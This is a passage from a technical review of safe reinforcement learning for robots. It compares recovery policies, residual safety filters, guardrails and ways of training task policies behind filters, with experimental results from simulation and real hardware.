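In the USB task described above, an unsafe event meant entering a forbidden area on the motherboard or pressing too hard. Shithil and Liu tested the final policy 50 times after each training session. In simulation, a robot had to pull a block from a stack or place a nut on a peg. All three versions in the table used the same recovery policy:

| Measure | Ordinary risk critic | SEVI, risk trigger only | SEVI, both triggers |
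|---|---|---|---|
| USB: unsafe events per session | 35 | 32 | 15 |
| USB: final success | 68% | 66% | 83% |
| Block: unsafe events in training | 220 | 234 | 154 |
| Block: final success | 75% | 77% | 81% |
| Nut: unsafe events in training | 358 | 360 | 310 |
| Nut: final success | 61% | 63% | 67% |

On the real arm, the average time between unsafe events rose from about 5 minutes to 12. Unsafe events fell by 20 per session, several times the variation between sessions. Nearly all of the gain came from the second trigger, since the middle column shows that the new critic was no better than the ordinary one when only its risk estimate counted.

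However, the uncertainty trigger did not work well alone. Across the three tasks, using both triggers led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using risk alone and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone. Uncertainty is low when a collision is about to happen in a familiar situation, so only the risk trigger can prevent it.

After 175 minutes in one USB session, SEVI's policy succeeded in 84% of attempts and took 7.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 69% and 11.4 seconds with the ordinary critic. Interventions became less frequent as the task policy improved. These results are some of the better evidence that a separate safety policy can save robot time, although they exclude the hours spent on recovery demonstrations.

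### Detecting failures in changed scenes

Those training sessions took place in the usual scenes. For a separate test of the critic, Shithil and Liu changed the scenes. They added objects and rearranged cables around the USB socket, and in simulation they moved the camera or the objects. The table gives the share of failing runs in which the critic raised an alarm and the share of safe runs in which it did not:

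| Task | Scenes | Failing runs detected | Safe runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB | Usual | 82% | 86% |
| USB | Changed | 57% | 91% |
| Block | Usual | 92% | 94% |
| Block | Changed | 73% | 88% |
| Nut | Usual | 66% | 83% |
| Nut | Changed | 48% | 83% |

In the changed USB scenes, SEVI missed 43% of the failing runs. It still had the highest balanced accuracy, 74%, compared with 64% for an ensemble of five critics and 58% for the ordinary risk critic. But the recovery policy may never start if a failure is missed, so even 74% is too low to rely on.

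A trigger that responds to unfamiliar scenes should go off more often when the scene changes, including in safe runs. In the USB task, however, false alarms fell from 14% to 9% when the scene changed, so the uncertainty must often have stayed below its threshold. Yet Shithil and Liu's measurements showed that the changed scenes were unusual. These scenes scored above 8.5 for distance from the training data, computed from the critic's internal features, while the usual scenes scored about 1.2.

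### Whether the evidence number means anything

SEVI's formula comes from *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which trains a network to output its own uncertainty without training on unfamiliar examples. Later papers have questioned these uncertainty estimates. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) calls the method a heuristic, not an exact measure of uncertainty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the values such methods produce can rank cases but have no absolute meaning. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) found that the uncertainty attributed to missing data does not vanish even with infinite data.

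The training objective penalises confident errors only for recorded actions, so it does not force the network to output low evidence for actions missing from the data. The network may still do so, depending on how it generalises.

Shithil and Liu have evidence that a critic's uncertainty is useful as a relative measure. They trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 failures from one place where the plug gets stuck, then tested them on 50 other failures from the same place. The uncertainty fell as the amount of training data rose. This supports comparing uncertainties within one task, with a threshold set on data from that task. However, the USB results suggest that the threshold does not remain suitable when the scene changes.

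Shithil and Liu's main objection to using an ensemble instead is that it is slower. On the real robot, their critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision and an ensemble of five critics took 8.2, but either was fast enough because the robot chose an action only every 100 milliseconds. The better argument for SEVI is that it detected more failures than the ensemble in all three tasks. Shithil and Liu did not compare SEVI with UNISafe, so it is unknown whether a world model would have done better with the same data.

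Like Recovery RL, SEVI does not guarantee that violations stay below any limit. Besides the repeated switching mentioned earlier, Shithil and Liu note the limitation that they did not optimise the recovery movements to be short.

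## Small safety corrections on a frozen policy

In SEVI and UNISafe, the safety policy acts only after a learned model detects danger. A residual filter instead adds a correction, usually a small one, to every action of a frozen task policy. Silver and colleagues used residuals to improve a controller's task performance, and robotics researchers still do. For example, *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* raised a frozen humanoid policy's success rates from 14–23% to about 64% with 15 to 76 minutes of robot practice.

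*ResSafe* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a residual for safety in humanoid robots. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to a robot hand that should not drop the object it holds. Chuang, Shah and colleagues trained everything in simulation and then ran the hand for 13.3 hours.

### A hand that should not drop a wineglass

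The hand has 16 joints and must use its fingers to move an object to a series of target positions and orientations, with the wrist turned in any direction. The objects were a real lightbulb and plastic copies of a knife, a wineglass and a rubber duck. An object counts as dropped when it is more than 30 cm from the hand, which is well beyond any target.

Each object has its own task policy, in two versions. One receives the object's position from a motion capture system, and the other sees only depth images from a camera on the wrist. Twenty times a second, the policy proposes a number between −1 and 1 for each joint. The filter observes the proposal, the joints, the direction of gravity and the object, and outputs a residual δ, with one number per joint:

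executed action = clip(proposal + δ, −1, 1)

On a joint that is already moving, a steady correction of 0.1 changes the commanded angle by about half a degree per step.

The formula is almost the same as SEditor's, but SEditor's baseline has to keep learning alongside the editor. Freezing the task policy worked on the hand, probably because the corrections were small. They averaged between 7% and 15% of the largest possible action, and the task policy had already learned to cope with random pushes and delayed commands.

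### What a correction costs

The filter learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with this reward for every step until the object falls:

reward = 1/(1 + w · ‖δ‖²/n)

Here ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared corrections and n is the number of joints, so ‖δ‖²/n is the average squared correction. The weight w sets how expensive corrections are:

| Correction on every joint | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
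| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.667 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

At w = 0.5, small corrections barely reduce the reward. A training episode lasts up to 400 steps, so correcting every joint by 0.1 throughout lowers the total reward by about 2 units. Dropping the object halfway through lowers it by about 200. Ignoring discounting, the 0.1 correction is worthwhile if it makes such a drop one percentage point less likely. A constant correction of 1.0 lowers the reward by 133 units, so it would have to make the drop 67 percentage points less likely.

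Chuang and colleagues also tried a penalty on the absolute size of the correction instead of its square, which penalizes small corrections relatively more and large ones relatively less. With the rubber duck in simulation and w = 0.5, the hand reached only 22% of its targets with the absolute penalty, compared with 80% with the squared penalty.

### Why the reward has to stay positive

The original ResSafe used a simpler reward, 1 − λ‖δ‖², where λ is a fixed weight, and this reward can be negative. Suppose λ is 1 and the hand can hold a slipping glass only with corrections of ‖δ‖² = 3 at each step. Each step then earns −2, so holding the glass for another 100 steps earns −200. Dropping it immediately ends the episode with no further reward or penalty, so the filter would learn to drop the glass.

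Qu and colleagues prevented this with a large penalty for ending an episode early. The penalty has to outweigh the negative rewards the filter could otherwise receive, so its size depends on λ and on the length of the episode. The new reward stays between 0 and 1 however large the correction is. In the same example with w = 0.5, each step gives a reward of 0.914, so holding the glass for 100 steps gives about 91, while dropping it still gives 0.

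Chuang and colleagues also removed the humanoid-specific terms, such as a reward for keeping the robot's base steady. Their filter therefore needs only a simulator, a frozen policy and a test for whether the object has fallen, with no task reward or recorded violations.

### Choosing w after training

The original ResSafe trains with one fixed weight, so changing the balance between safety and task performance requires another training run. Chuang and colleagues instead drew a random weight w between 0 and 2 for each episode and gave it to the network as an input. The network learns to act at every weight in that range, so the operator can choose one while the robot is in use.

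At w = 0, corrections carry no penalty and the filter can override the task policy completely. In simulation, this setting generally delayed the first drop longest and reached the fewest targets. At w = 2, the hand stays close to the frozen policy. Chuang and colleagues chose w = 0.5 for the real hand because it prevented most of the drops that w = 0 did while reducing success much less.

The weight w does not correspond directly to a risk limit. An operator who wants at most one drop per thousand targets has to run the filter at several weights and count the drops. The suitable weight will also differ between objects, since the success rate fell far more for the duck than for the others as w decreased.

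### 4,800 targets on the real hand

Chuang and colleagues tested both versions of the task policy, each with and without the filter, on four objects and six wrist orientations. Each of these 96 runs had 50 targets, with ten seconds per target, and all four configurations attempted the same sequence of targets. A target counted as reached if the object came within 2 cm and 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of it. The table gives results without and then with the filter, out of 300 targets per object:

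| Object | Drops, motion capture | Targets reached, motion capture | Drops, camera | Targets reached, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | 2 → 0 | 297 → 292 | 3 → 0 | 284 → 278 |
| Rubber duck | 7 → 2 | 291 → 262 | 12 → 2 | 264 → 233 |
| Knife | 4 → 1 | 288 → 281 | 22 → 4 | 163 → 146 |
| Wineglass | 3 → 1 | 266 → 263 | 51 → 40 | 151 → 143 |
| All objects | 16 → 4 | 95.2% → 91.5% | 88 → 46 | 71.8% → 66.7% |

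With motion capture, drops became 75% less frequent, going from one every 12.5 minutes to one every 50. With the camera, they became about half as frequent, going from one every 2.3 minutes to one every 4.3. If the filter had no effect and drops were independent, a split as uneven as the 16 to 4 drops with motion capture would occur only about 1% of the time. The motion-capture result across all objects is therefore fairly solid, but the counts for individual objects are too small to compare.

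With the corrections, the policy reached 44 fewer targets with motion capture and 62 fewer with the camera, or nearly four lost targets per prevented drop with motion capture and one and a half with the camera. Whether this is a good trade depends on the object. Missing four targets is worthwhile if it saves a real wineglass, but a dropped rubber duck can be picked up again. The duck accounts for more than half of the lost targets and also received the largest corrections.

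The success rate fell more when the object had to be positioned more precisely. With a tolerance of 1 cm and 0.2 radians, it fell from 75.6% to 67.2% with motion capture and from 38.3% to 31.8% with the camera.

For a long job, the time until the first drop may matter more than the success rate. With motion capture, the hand reached an average of 42.9 targets before its first drop with the filter and 31.8 without it. With the camera, the averages were 26.0 and 17.8.

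### Why the filter did little for the wineglass

With the camera, the wineglass fell 51 times without the filter and 40 times with it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 30% of the time, so the filter may not have helped. The other three objects together, also with the camera, fell 37 times without the filter and 6 times with it.

The hand itself can hold the glass. With motion capture and no filter, it dropped the glass only three times in 300 targets. Chuang and colleagues blame the camera images. The camera-based task policy also estimates where the object is, and the researchers compared these estimates with the motion capture data. The estimates were as accurate as in simulation for the duck and the lightbulb, but for the knife and the wineglass they were sometimes badly wrong in ways that never occurred in simulation.

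The filter receives the same images as the task policy, so it is likely to be wrong at the same moments and fail to correct the policy's errors. The size of the corrections fits this explanation. For the wineglass, the camera gave poorer information than motion capture and the policy dropped the glass 17 times as often, yet the average correction was only 6.6%, compared with 8.9% with motion capture.

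One reason may be how the camera-based filter was trained. Chuang and colleagues first trained a filter that was given the object's position, then trained a second network to reproduce its corrections using depth images. If two situations look the same in the depth images but need opposite corrections, the second network does best by outputting something in between, close to zero.

However, bad images cannot be the whole explanation, because the knife had the same kind of errors and its drops still fell from 22 to 4. The glass was heavier and wider than the knife, so the fingers may have had less time to react, but none of the experiments tested this. Running the motion-capture filter on top of the camera-based task policy would show how much of the problem comes from the filter's input.

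### Four hours of training or 28

The filter took 2.5 hours to train on one graphics processor, plus 1.8 hours for the camera-based copy. Training the task policy took 28 to 30 hours per object, or 42 for the wineglass. Chuang and colleagues argue that if they instead raised the penalty for dropping the object in the task policy's reward, they would have to repeat all of the task policy's training for each penalty they wanted to try.

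This comparison somewhat favours the filter. The first and longest stage of task training takes 15 hours or more and produces a policy that relies on information available only in a simulator. A later stage fine-tunes a version for the real robot in less than three hours. A designer could raise the drop penalty in that later stage alone, which would take about as long as training the filter with motion capture. The camera-based policy would need another 10 hours. Chuang and colleagues did not try this, so their results do not show that a separate filter gives a better balance than a more cautious task policy.

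The time for the filter also covers only one training run. The researchers trained three filters for each object, which took about 7.5 hours before the copying stage, and kept the one with the highest success rate in simulation. Keeping the best of three may matter a lot. The filter chosen for the duck reached 91.3% of targets in simulation at w = 0.5, while the average over three runs in the penalty test was 80.4%. If these were the same three runs, the other two averaged about 75%.

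Neither the task policy nor the filter needed training on the real hand, but the designers had to calibrate the simulator carefully. They recorded 240 movements of a single motor on a test bench, about 24 minutes of motion, and measured the delays in the hand and the camera. Measuring one motor suits a hand whose motors are all alike. The wineglass results suggest that images are harder to simulate than motors.

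### Filters that switch or search

In simulation, Chuang and colleagues compared ResSafe with two filters whose critics estimate the reachability value. The safety margin is 30 cm minus the distance between the object and the hand.

The switching filter works like that of Nakamura and colleagues and changes to a safety policy's fallback action when its critic predicts a drop. The searching filter looks for a compromise that satisfies:

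value of the executed action ≥ β · value of the fallback action

Suppose the fallback action has a value of 10 cm and β is 0.9. An action then needs a value of at least 9 cm. If the proposed action has a value of only 6 cm, the filter evaluates 16 actions on the line between the proposed action and the fallback, and executes the one closest to the proposed action with a value of at least 9 cm. A higher β makes the filter intervene earlier. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also searches for the nearest acceptable action, but trains the task policy together with the filter.

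The comparison used the rubber duck with its exact position, in about 51,000 attempts per method. The table includes three settings of the searching filter:

| Filter | Targets reached | Drops per 100 targets | Average correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1 | – |
| ResSafe, w = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5 | 15.3% |
| Searching, least cautious | 87.4% | 6.6 | 10.8% |
| Searching, medium | 84.7% | 6.0 | 14.4% |
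| Searching, most cautious | 82.0% | 4.8 | 17.2% |
| Switching | 79.3% | 8.2 | 16.5% |

ResSafe reached 9 points more of the targets than the searching filter did, at nearly the same drop rate. On average, the switching filter changed actions about as much as ResSafe did, but it prevented few drops and lost the most targets.

Chuang and colleagues suggest a reason. Many drops came without warning, when an object that seemed firmly gripped slipped after a barely visible change in finger motion. The switching and searching filters must predict that an action is dangerous before they intervene, whereas ResSafe can make the grip a little safer at every step without identifying dangerous moments. This would also explain why switching does better in tasks where danger builds up visibly, such as when a gripper approaches a vase.

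ResSafe can also train its critic on exact information from the simulator, such as the forces on the fingertips, because only its policy runs on the robot. The other two filters need their critics at run time, so those critics have to learn from what the robot can observe.

The result may not carry over to the real hand, where Chuang and colleagues ran only ResSafe. In simulation, ResSafe lowered the success rate on the duck by less than one point. On the real hand, it lowered it by almost ten points, from 97% to 87%, about as much as the most cautious searching filter did in simulation. The comparison also covers only one object, and the other two filters used a different learning algorithm. The comparison is good evidence that constant small corrections can compete with switching, but weak evidence that they are generally better.

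### A filter that cannot see the target

The filter does not receive the target position, and its reward does not depend on reaching the target. Its only information about the task policy's goal is the proposed action. Suppose two corrections of the same size would secure a slipping glass equally well, but one moves the glass towards the target and the other moves it away. Nothing in the filter's reward favours the first. SEditor's loss would favour it, because that loss measures the task value of the executed action.

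Several further tests on the hand show what this costs when the object is in little danger:

- **Spinning a lightbulb.** The hand had to hold the bulb at a target and turn it. With the palm up, it managed 1.24 turns per target without the filter and 0.74 with it. With the palm down, it managed 0.63 and 0.36. The bulb never fell in either case, so the filter reduced performance without preventing anything.
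- **Harder targets.** Many of these lay outside the region used in training. The hand reached 28 to 42 of 50 targets per object without the filter and 19 to 39 with it. Only the wineglass fell, twice in each case.
- **A moving arm.** The hand had to keep an object turning while the arm swung it about. The object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 without. In 3 of 10 trials with the lightbulb held high, however, the filter kept hold of the bulb but stopped it from turning.

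The filter is rewarded for holding on to the object, and keeping the object still is often the safest way to do that. A higher w reduces this tendency to keep the object still, but it also reduces the filter's protection.

Success rates were also lower with the filter in three longer tasks that combined arm and hand movements, even at the mild setting of w = 1.5. Flipping a wineglass succeeded in 7 of 10 trials without the filter and 6 of 10 with it, screwing in a lightbulb in 4 of 5 and 3 of 5, and standing a duck upright in 7 of 10 and 3 of 10. With so few trials, chance could explain the differences, but the tasks also involved situations absent from the filter's training. For example, a bulb no longer moves freely once it catches the thread of a socket, and the filter was trained only to keep objects from falling, not to let the fingers turn a bulb in that position. Chuang and colleagues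 say the causes are hard to separate because the scripted arm movements also caused failures.

Giving the filter the target as an input would help it predict the task policy's next moves, but its reward would still not favour corrections that help with the task. Adding the task reward would favour them, but would bring back the conflict between safety and task performance. A third option is to adapt the task policy to the filter. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) does this, after finding that a policy and a filter designed independently are mismatched in their information, objectives and dynamics.

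A new task policy also needs a new filter, because the filter learns how one particular policy behaves. A new object needs one too. Each filter takes a few hours to train, which is manageable for four objects but would be a burden for a household robot that handles hundreds.

### Accept, correct or take over

A residual filter uses one network for everything from a slight adjustment to a complete reversal. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, divide these cases among separate components. Their guardrail also protects a frozen policy, and makes one of three decisions about each proposed action:

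1. If the risk is low, the robot executes the action unchanged.
2. If the risk is moderate, the guardrail looks for a similar action with a lower risk. It samples nearby actions and also moves the proposal in the direction that lowers the estimated risk. It accepts the result only if the action is safer and still close to the proposal.
3. If a collision is likely, a recovery policy takes over for a short time.

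The decision depends on a safety critic with two outputs. One estimates the risk of a collision. The other adds up a milder cost for being close to an obstacle and moving towards it. The second output rises before the first, while a small correction can still help. Recovery RL has only the first kind of estimate, so it either does nothing or takes over completely.

Chen and Nan first trained the critic on recorded data that included collisions. The critic and the recovery policy then continued to learn while the guardrail was active. In three simulated settings, the share of episodes with a collision fell as follows:

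| Task | Frozen policy alone | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 59% | 29% |
| Large maze | 65% | 41% |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 70% | 0% |
| Arm lifting an object over a wall | 94% | 13% |

In the wall task, success rose from 90% to 95%, probably because the arm no longer got stuck against the wall. The reaching arm succeeded every time with the safety correction. It had no collisions in 100 episodes, but that is still consistent with a true collision rate of 3%. The method has limits, since the robot still hit a wall in 29% to 41% of maze episodes.

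Chen and Nan also removed parts of the guardrail and found that small corrections and recovery deal with different stages of danger and work best together. Their results do not show whether three separate decisions are better than a single residual. A critic gets plenty of warning when an arm approaches a wall, but none when a glass suddenly slips. One practical advantage of the guardrail over ResSafe is that its critic outputs a risk estimate, which could also be used to warn people nearby or call an operator, while ResSafe's filter outputs only a correction.

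## Training the two policies together or apart

ResSafe needs retraining for each new task policy. A safety filter that worked with many task policies, or with one that was still learning, would avoid this. Such a filter is difficult to train because it and the task policy each affect the data the other learns from.

A correction changes where the robot goes. If a filter always stops the gripper 5 cm from the vase, the task policy's data contain no states closer than that. A correction also changes an action's apparent effect, since a proposed push near the vase leads to a retreat. As long as the filter makes unsafe proposals harmless, the task policy may keep making them. The filter's data also depend on the task policy. If the filter was trained alongside a slow task policy, a faster one can bring the gripper towards the vase at speeds missing from the filter's data.

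### Different proposals, same movement

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways of training a task policy behind a filter that moves unsafe actions to the nearest safe one:

- **Training on the proposed action.** The filter counts as part of the environment, and the Q function learns the value of each proposal. Relabelling in Recovery RL does the same.
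- **Training on the executed action.** The filter counts as the last layer of the policy. The Q function learns the value of the executed action, and the algorithm works backwards through the filter to find how a different proposal would have changed that action.

Both run into a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Suppose the filter limits forward movement to 0.4, and the task value is 10 times the executed movement. The last column subtracts a penalty of 10 times the squared correction:

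| Proposed movement | Executed movement | Task value | Value with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.5 |

The filter caps the executed movement at 0.4, so the task value is the same for every proposal above that. A policy that proposes 0.9 therefore gets no training signal to propose less. Backpropagating through the filter doesn't change this, because a proposal of 0.8 is also executed as 0.4. The penalty restores a slope towards 0.4. It doesn't affect sideways movement, because the filter doesn't correct it.

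Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both versions. With some algorithms, such as A2C, even the updates are identical. A2C's value function takes only the state as input, and the algorithm adjusts the probability of the proposed action in either version. With TD3, whose Q function also takes the action as input, training on proposals did clearly better in three of four simulated tasks. One reason is that a learned Q function is never perfectly flat, so its errors can still change the policy, whereas the filter's zero slope is exact.

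Adding a penalty or a similar term let the executed-action version match or beat the other, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Penalties helped A2C most in balancing tasks, where the safe action is usually also the best one, but slightly hurt it in a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles.

Failure-Aware RL and SEVI use a simpler method, storing the executed action as if the task policy had chosen it. The data then don't show what the unsafe proposal led to, which probably explains why Recovery RL rarely succeeded without relabelling. Daneshmand and colleagues objected that relabelling biases on-policy methods. That objection doesn't seem to apply if the filter stays fixed during each update, because the filtered environment is then an ordinary one and the current policy produced every proposal.

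### What a perfect filter would cost

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a task policy can learn behind a filter without losing any long-run return. The filter has to be perfect, meaning that it blocks every action that could make a later failure unavoidable and changes no others. The argument has two halves:

1. Every executed action is safe, so the filtered policy cannot earn more than the best safe policy.
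2. The best safe policy's actions pass through unchanged, so the task policy can learn to propose them and earn just as much.

The second half fails if the filter is too cautious. If it blocks a passable gap between the vase and the wall, the arm has to take a detour however long the policy trains. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly the policy learns.

The same filter works for any number of task policies, as long as the robot's physics and the definition of failure don't change. The reachability filters described above are well suited to this reuse because their estimates, unlike those of Recovery RL's critic, don't depend on the task policy.

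Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated car with two tasks. One relied on a learned safety value and allowed some violations, but fewer than the methods without a filter. The other simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. With this second filter, there were no violations in five training runs per task, and final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered training. The violation count excludes any failures while the filter was learning. A real robot would also need an accurate simulator for this check.

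Filtering can also speed up learning. In the task where the car had to circle quickly inside a walled square, the policy trained with the second filter learned faster than the others because it wasted less time on crashes. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a grid world with lava, where shielded agents reached high rewards early, while an unshielded one fell into the lava throughout training.

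### FAITH with a joint and a fixed filter

FAITH, Zhang and colleagues' editor method, normally trains the filter and the task policy together. The task policy learns by PPO from its proposed actions and the rewards that followed. The safety critic and the filter learn off-policy from a large store of experience, which keeps old violations and near misses so that the filter keeps training on them as the task policy improves.

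To find out whether joint training was necessary, Zhang and colleagues took a finished filter, froze it and trained a new task policy through it. They also trained a version in which the task policy did not learn from the filter's effects. One test used the simulated driving task. In the other, a point moved along a line and had to stay within one unit of the centre, while the reward pulled it two units out:

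| Training | Driving: return | Driving: safe episodes | Line: return | Line: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and policy together | 19.20 | 100% | −220.6 | 100% |
| New policy through a fixed filter | 18.46 | 100% | −221.1 | 99.98% |
| Policy not trained through the filter | 8.96 | 98.4% | −230.5 | 97.5% |

Joint training yielded slightly more reward than training through the fixed filter, by 0.7 in driving and 0.5 on the line. Both yielded about 10 more than training the task policy without the filter. Most of the gain therefore came from training the task policy with a filter in place, and continuing to train the filter added little.

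However, the fixed filter was not entirely independent, because it came from a joint run on the same task and had already learned from the states that a task policy visits. Its training also included randomly chosen proposals, which probably helped it deal with a new policy. Using the filter on a different task would be a harder test.

Joint training also may not produce the data a filter needs. In some episodes, FAITH gives control of the robot to a separate backup policy trained only for safety. It uses these episodes to train the filter but not the task policy. Without this data, the share of safe episodes fell to 84% on the line, where it varied greatly between runs, and to 97.7% in driving.

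### Adding the filter only at deployment

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) report that adding a safety filter to an already trained controller often makes it perform worse, and that training with the filter improves performance. They tested this in simulation and on a real Crazyflie drone.

*Turning Safety into Competence* gives a more detailed comparison, using a game between two four-legged robots. Each tries to reach the other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The method, S2C, first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the task policies with this filter in place and keeps the same filter for the final games.

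The researchers also trained four kinds of policy without the filter and tested each one with and without it. In the second game, one robot only attacks and the other only defends. Each cell gives the percentage without and then with the filter:

| Training method | Equal roles: wins | Equal roles: safe games | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
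| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |
| S2C, tested only with its filter | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |

With equal roles, the filter prevented the Lagrangian policy's violations in 22 of every 100 games but added only 7 wins, even though a violation loses the game. In the attacking and defending game, three of the four policies won less often with the filter, and the best of them was no safer either. The researchers explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play.

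The policy in the first row is the closest comparison with S2C because it used the same learning algorithm, network and training schedule. With the same filter at deployment, it won 51% and 46% of its games, while S2C won about 77% in both cases. This is strong evidence for training with the filter in place, at least in a game where an opponent exploits hesitation.

The robot tests are weaker evidence. Against a human opponent, S2C reached the target line in 7 of 10 attacks, compared with 5 of 10 for the best other policy, and chance could easily explain that difference. The other policies ran without the filter, so these trials also don't isolate the effect of training with it.

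### Blending in the safe action gradually

Cao, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the sudden change of control is itself harmful. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), they point out that a complete takeover makes the executed action independent of the proposal. This is the most extreme form of action aliasing. Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions instead:

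executed action = (1 − b) · task action + b · safe action

The weight b depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge:

b = (e^(k(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^k − 1)

The sharpness k controls how late the safe action comes in. AutoSafe learns k along with the task policy, within a range of 1 to 25:

| Margin m | b at k = 1 | b at k = 5 | b at k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
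| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At b = 0.6, changing the task action by 0.1 still changes the executed action by 0.04, so the task policy can learn from the result. Exploration noise also shrinks to 40% of its usual size, which makes accidental violations less likely. At the edge itself, the safe controller still takes over completely.

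Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with SimplexRL, which switches abruptly but uses the same safe controller and the same measure of safety. Each result is an average over five training runs:

| Simulated task | Return, switching | Return, blending | Violations, switching | Violations, blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 477.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Controlling blood glucose | −124.0 | −131.2 | 0 | 0 |
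| Flying a quadrotor to a target | 17.5 | 740.8 | 50 | 0 |
| Walking over uneven ground | 1,880.5 | 2,015.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Abrupt switching can ruin learning, but it did so only on the quadrotor task. Switching did slightly better on the glucose task, and the difference on the walking task was much smaller than the variation between runs.

In a further test with the cart, the safe controller always pulled the cart to the centre, while the task was to hold it at the centre, 0.1 metres away or 0.2 metres away. With switching, the safe controller took over less often at first, but at the two off-centre targets this decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, when the Q function's errors rose sharply. With blending, b kept falling at every target.

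*Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (2023) also supports moderate corrections during training. The researchers varied a factor that suppresses risky actions. In a noisy simulation, a mild setting of about 0.5 prepared the policy best for the filter, while a factor of zero made learning diverge, probably because the robot explored too little.

Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a real cart and pole in three runs, and b fell as the policy improved. They did not run the switching method on the hardware. Both methods need a controller that engineers have derived from a model of the robot, which would be hard to obtain for a gripper pushing cups.

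### Why the results differ

The learning algorithm is one possible explanation for the failure, but neither SAC nor switching is enough to cause it. FAITH and S2C use PPO or a closely related algorithm, while Cao and colleagues use SAC, whose Q function takes the action as input and is therefore more exposed to aliasing. Oh and colleagues also use SAC, with filters that replace the whole action, and their policies learn well.

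How often the filter intervenes and how strongly its corrections oppose the task probably matter more. Oh and colleagues tried to approximate the largest safe region, so their filters intervened only when necessary. The switching controller in the AutoSafe comparison has a smaller safe region, calculated from a simplified model, and steers towards a fixed point whatever the task is. FAITH and S2C usually change the proposal only as far as safety requires, so the executed action still depends on the proposal. None of the studies varied these factors separately across the methods, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

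### A fixed filter that made things worse

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the largest failure of a fixed filter in *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators*. They simulated two tasks in which a robot moves objects through water. In the first, it pushes a floating cube into a target region with a jet of water. In the second, it uses a spatula to bring two floating objects together.

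A neural network learned how the robot's commands move the objects. At each step, the online filter feeds it all the commands so far, observes the objects, and calculates the smallest change to the next command that should bring them to the target and keep them there. If the change would be too large, the filter assumes that the network is wrong and leaves the command alone. The offline filter follows earlier work that needed complete trajectories of a fixed length. The table gives the share of safe trajectories:

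| Filter | Pushing the cube | Gathering two objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Offline, fixed | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Online | 80.2% | 63.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a filter must adapt to the current policy and surroundings, but their experiment shows only the value of reacting to current water conditions, not of retraining the filter. The online filter recalculates its correction from new observations, but its network doesn't learn during the run, and the task policy is the same hand-written controller in all three rows.

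Here, a trajectory counts as "safe" if the objects reach the target and stay there, which most other papers would call success. Even with the online filter, the cube was outside its target for 170 of 200 steps on average, compared with 179 without a filter. The gathering percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, so they may come from as few as 11 runs.

### When separate training is enough

A separately trained filter can stay unchanged when the task changes, as long as the physics stays the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart and then made the episodes longer. Without the shield, the policy's probability of staying safe fell from 100% to almost zero. The shield kept it at 100% because its model of the cart was still correct.

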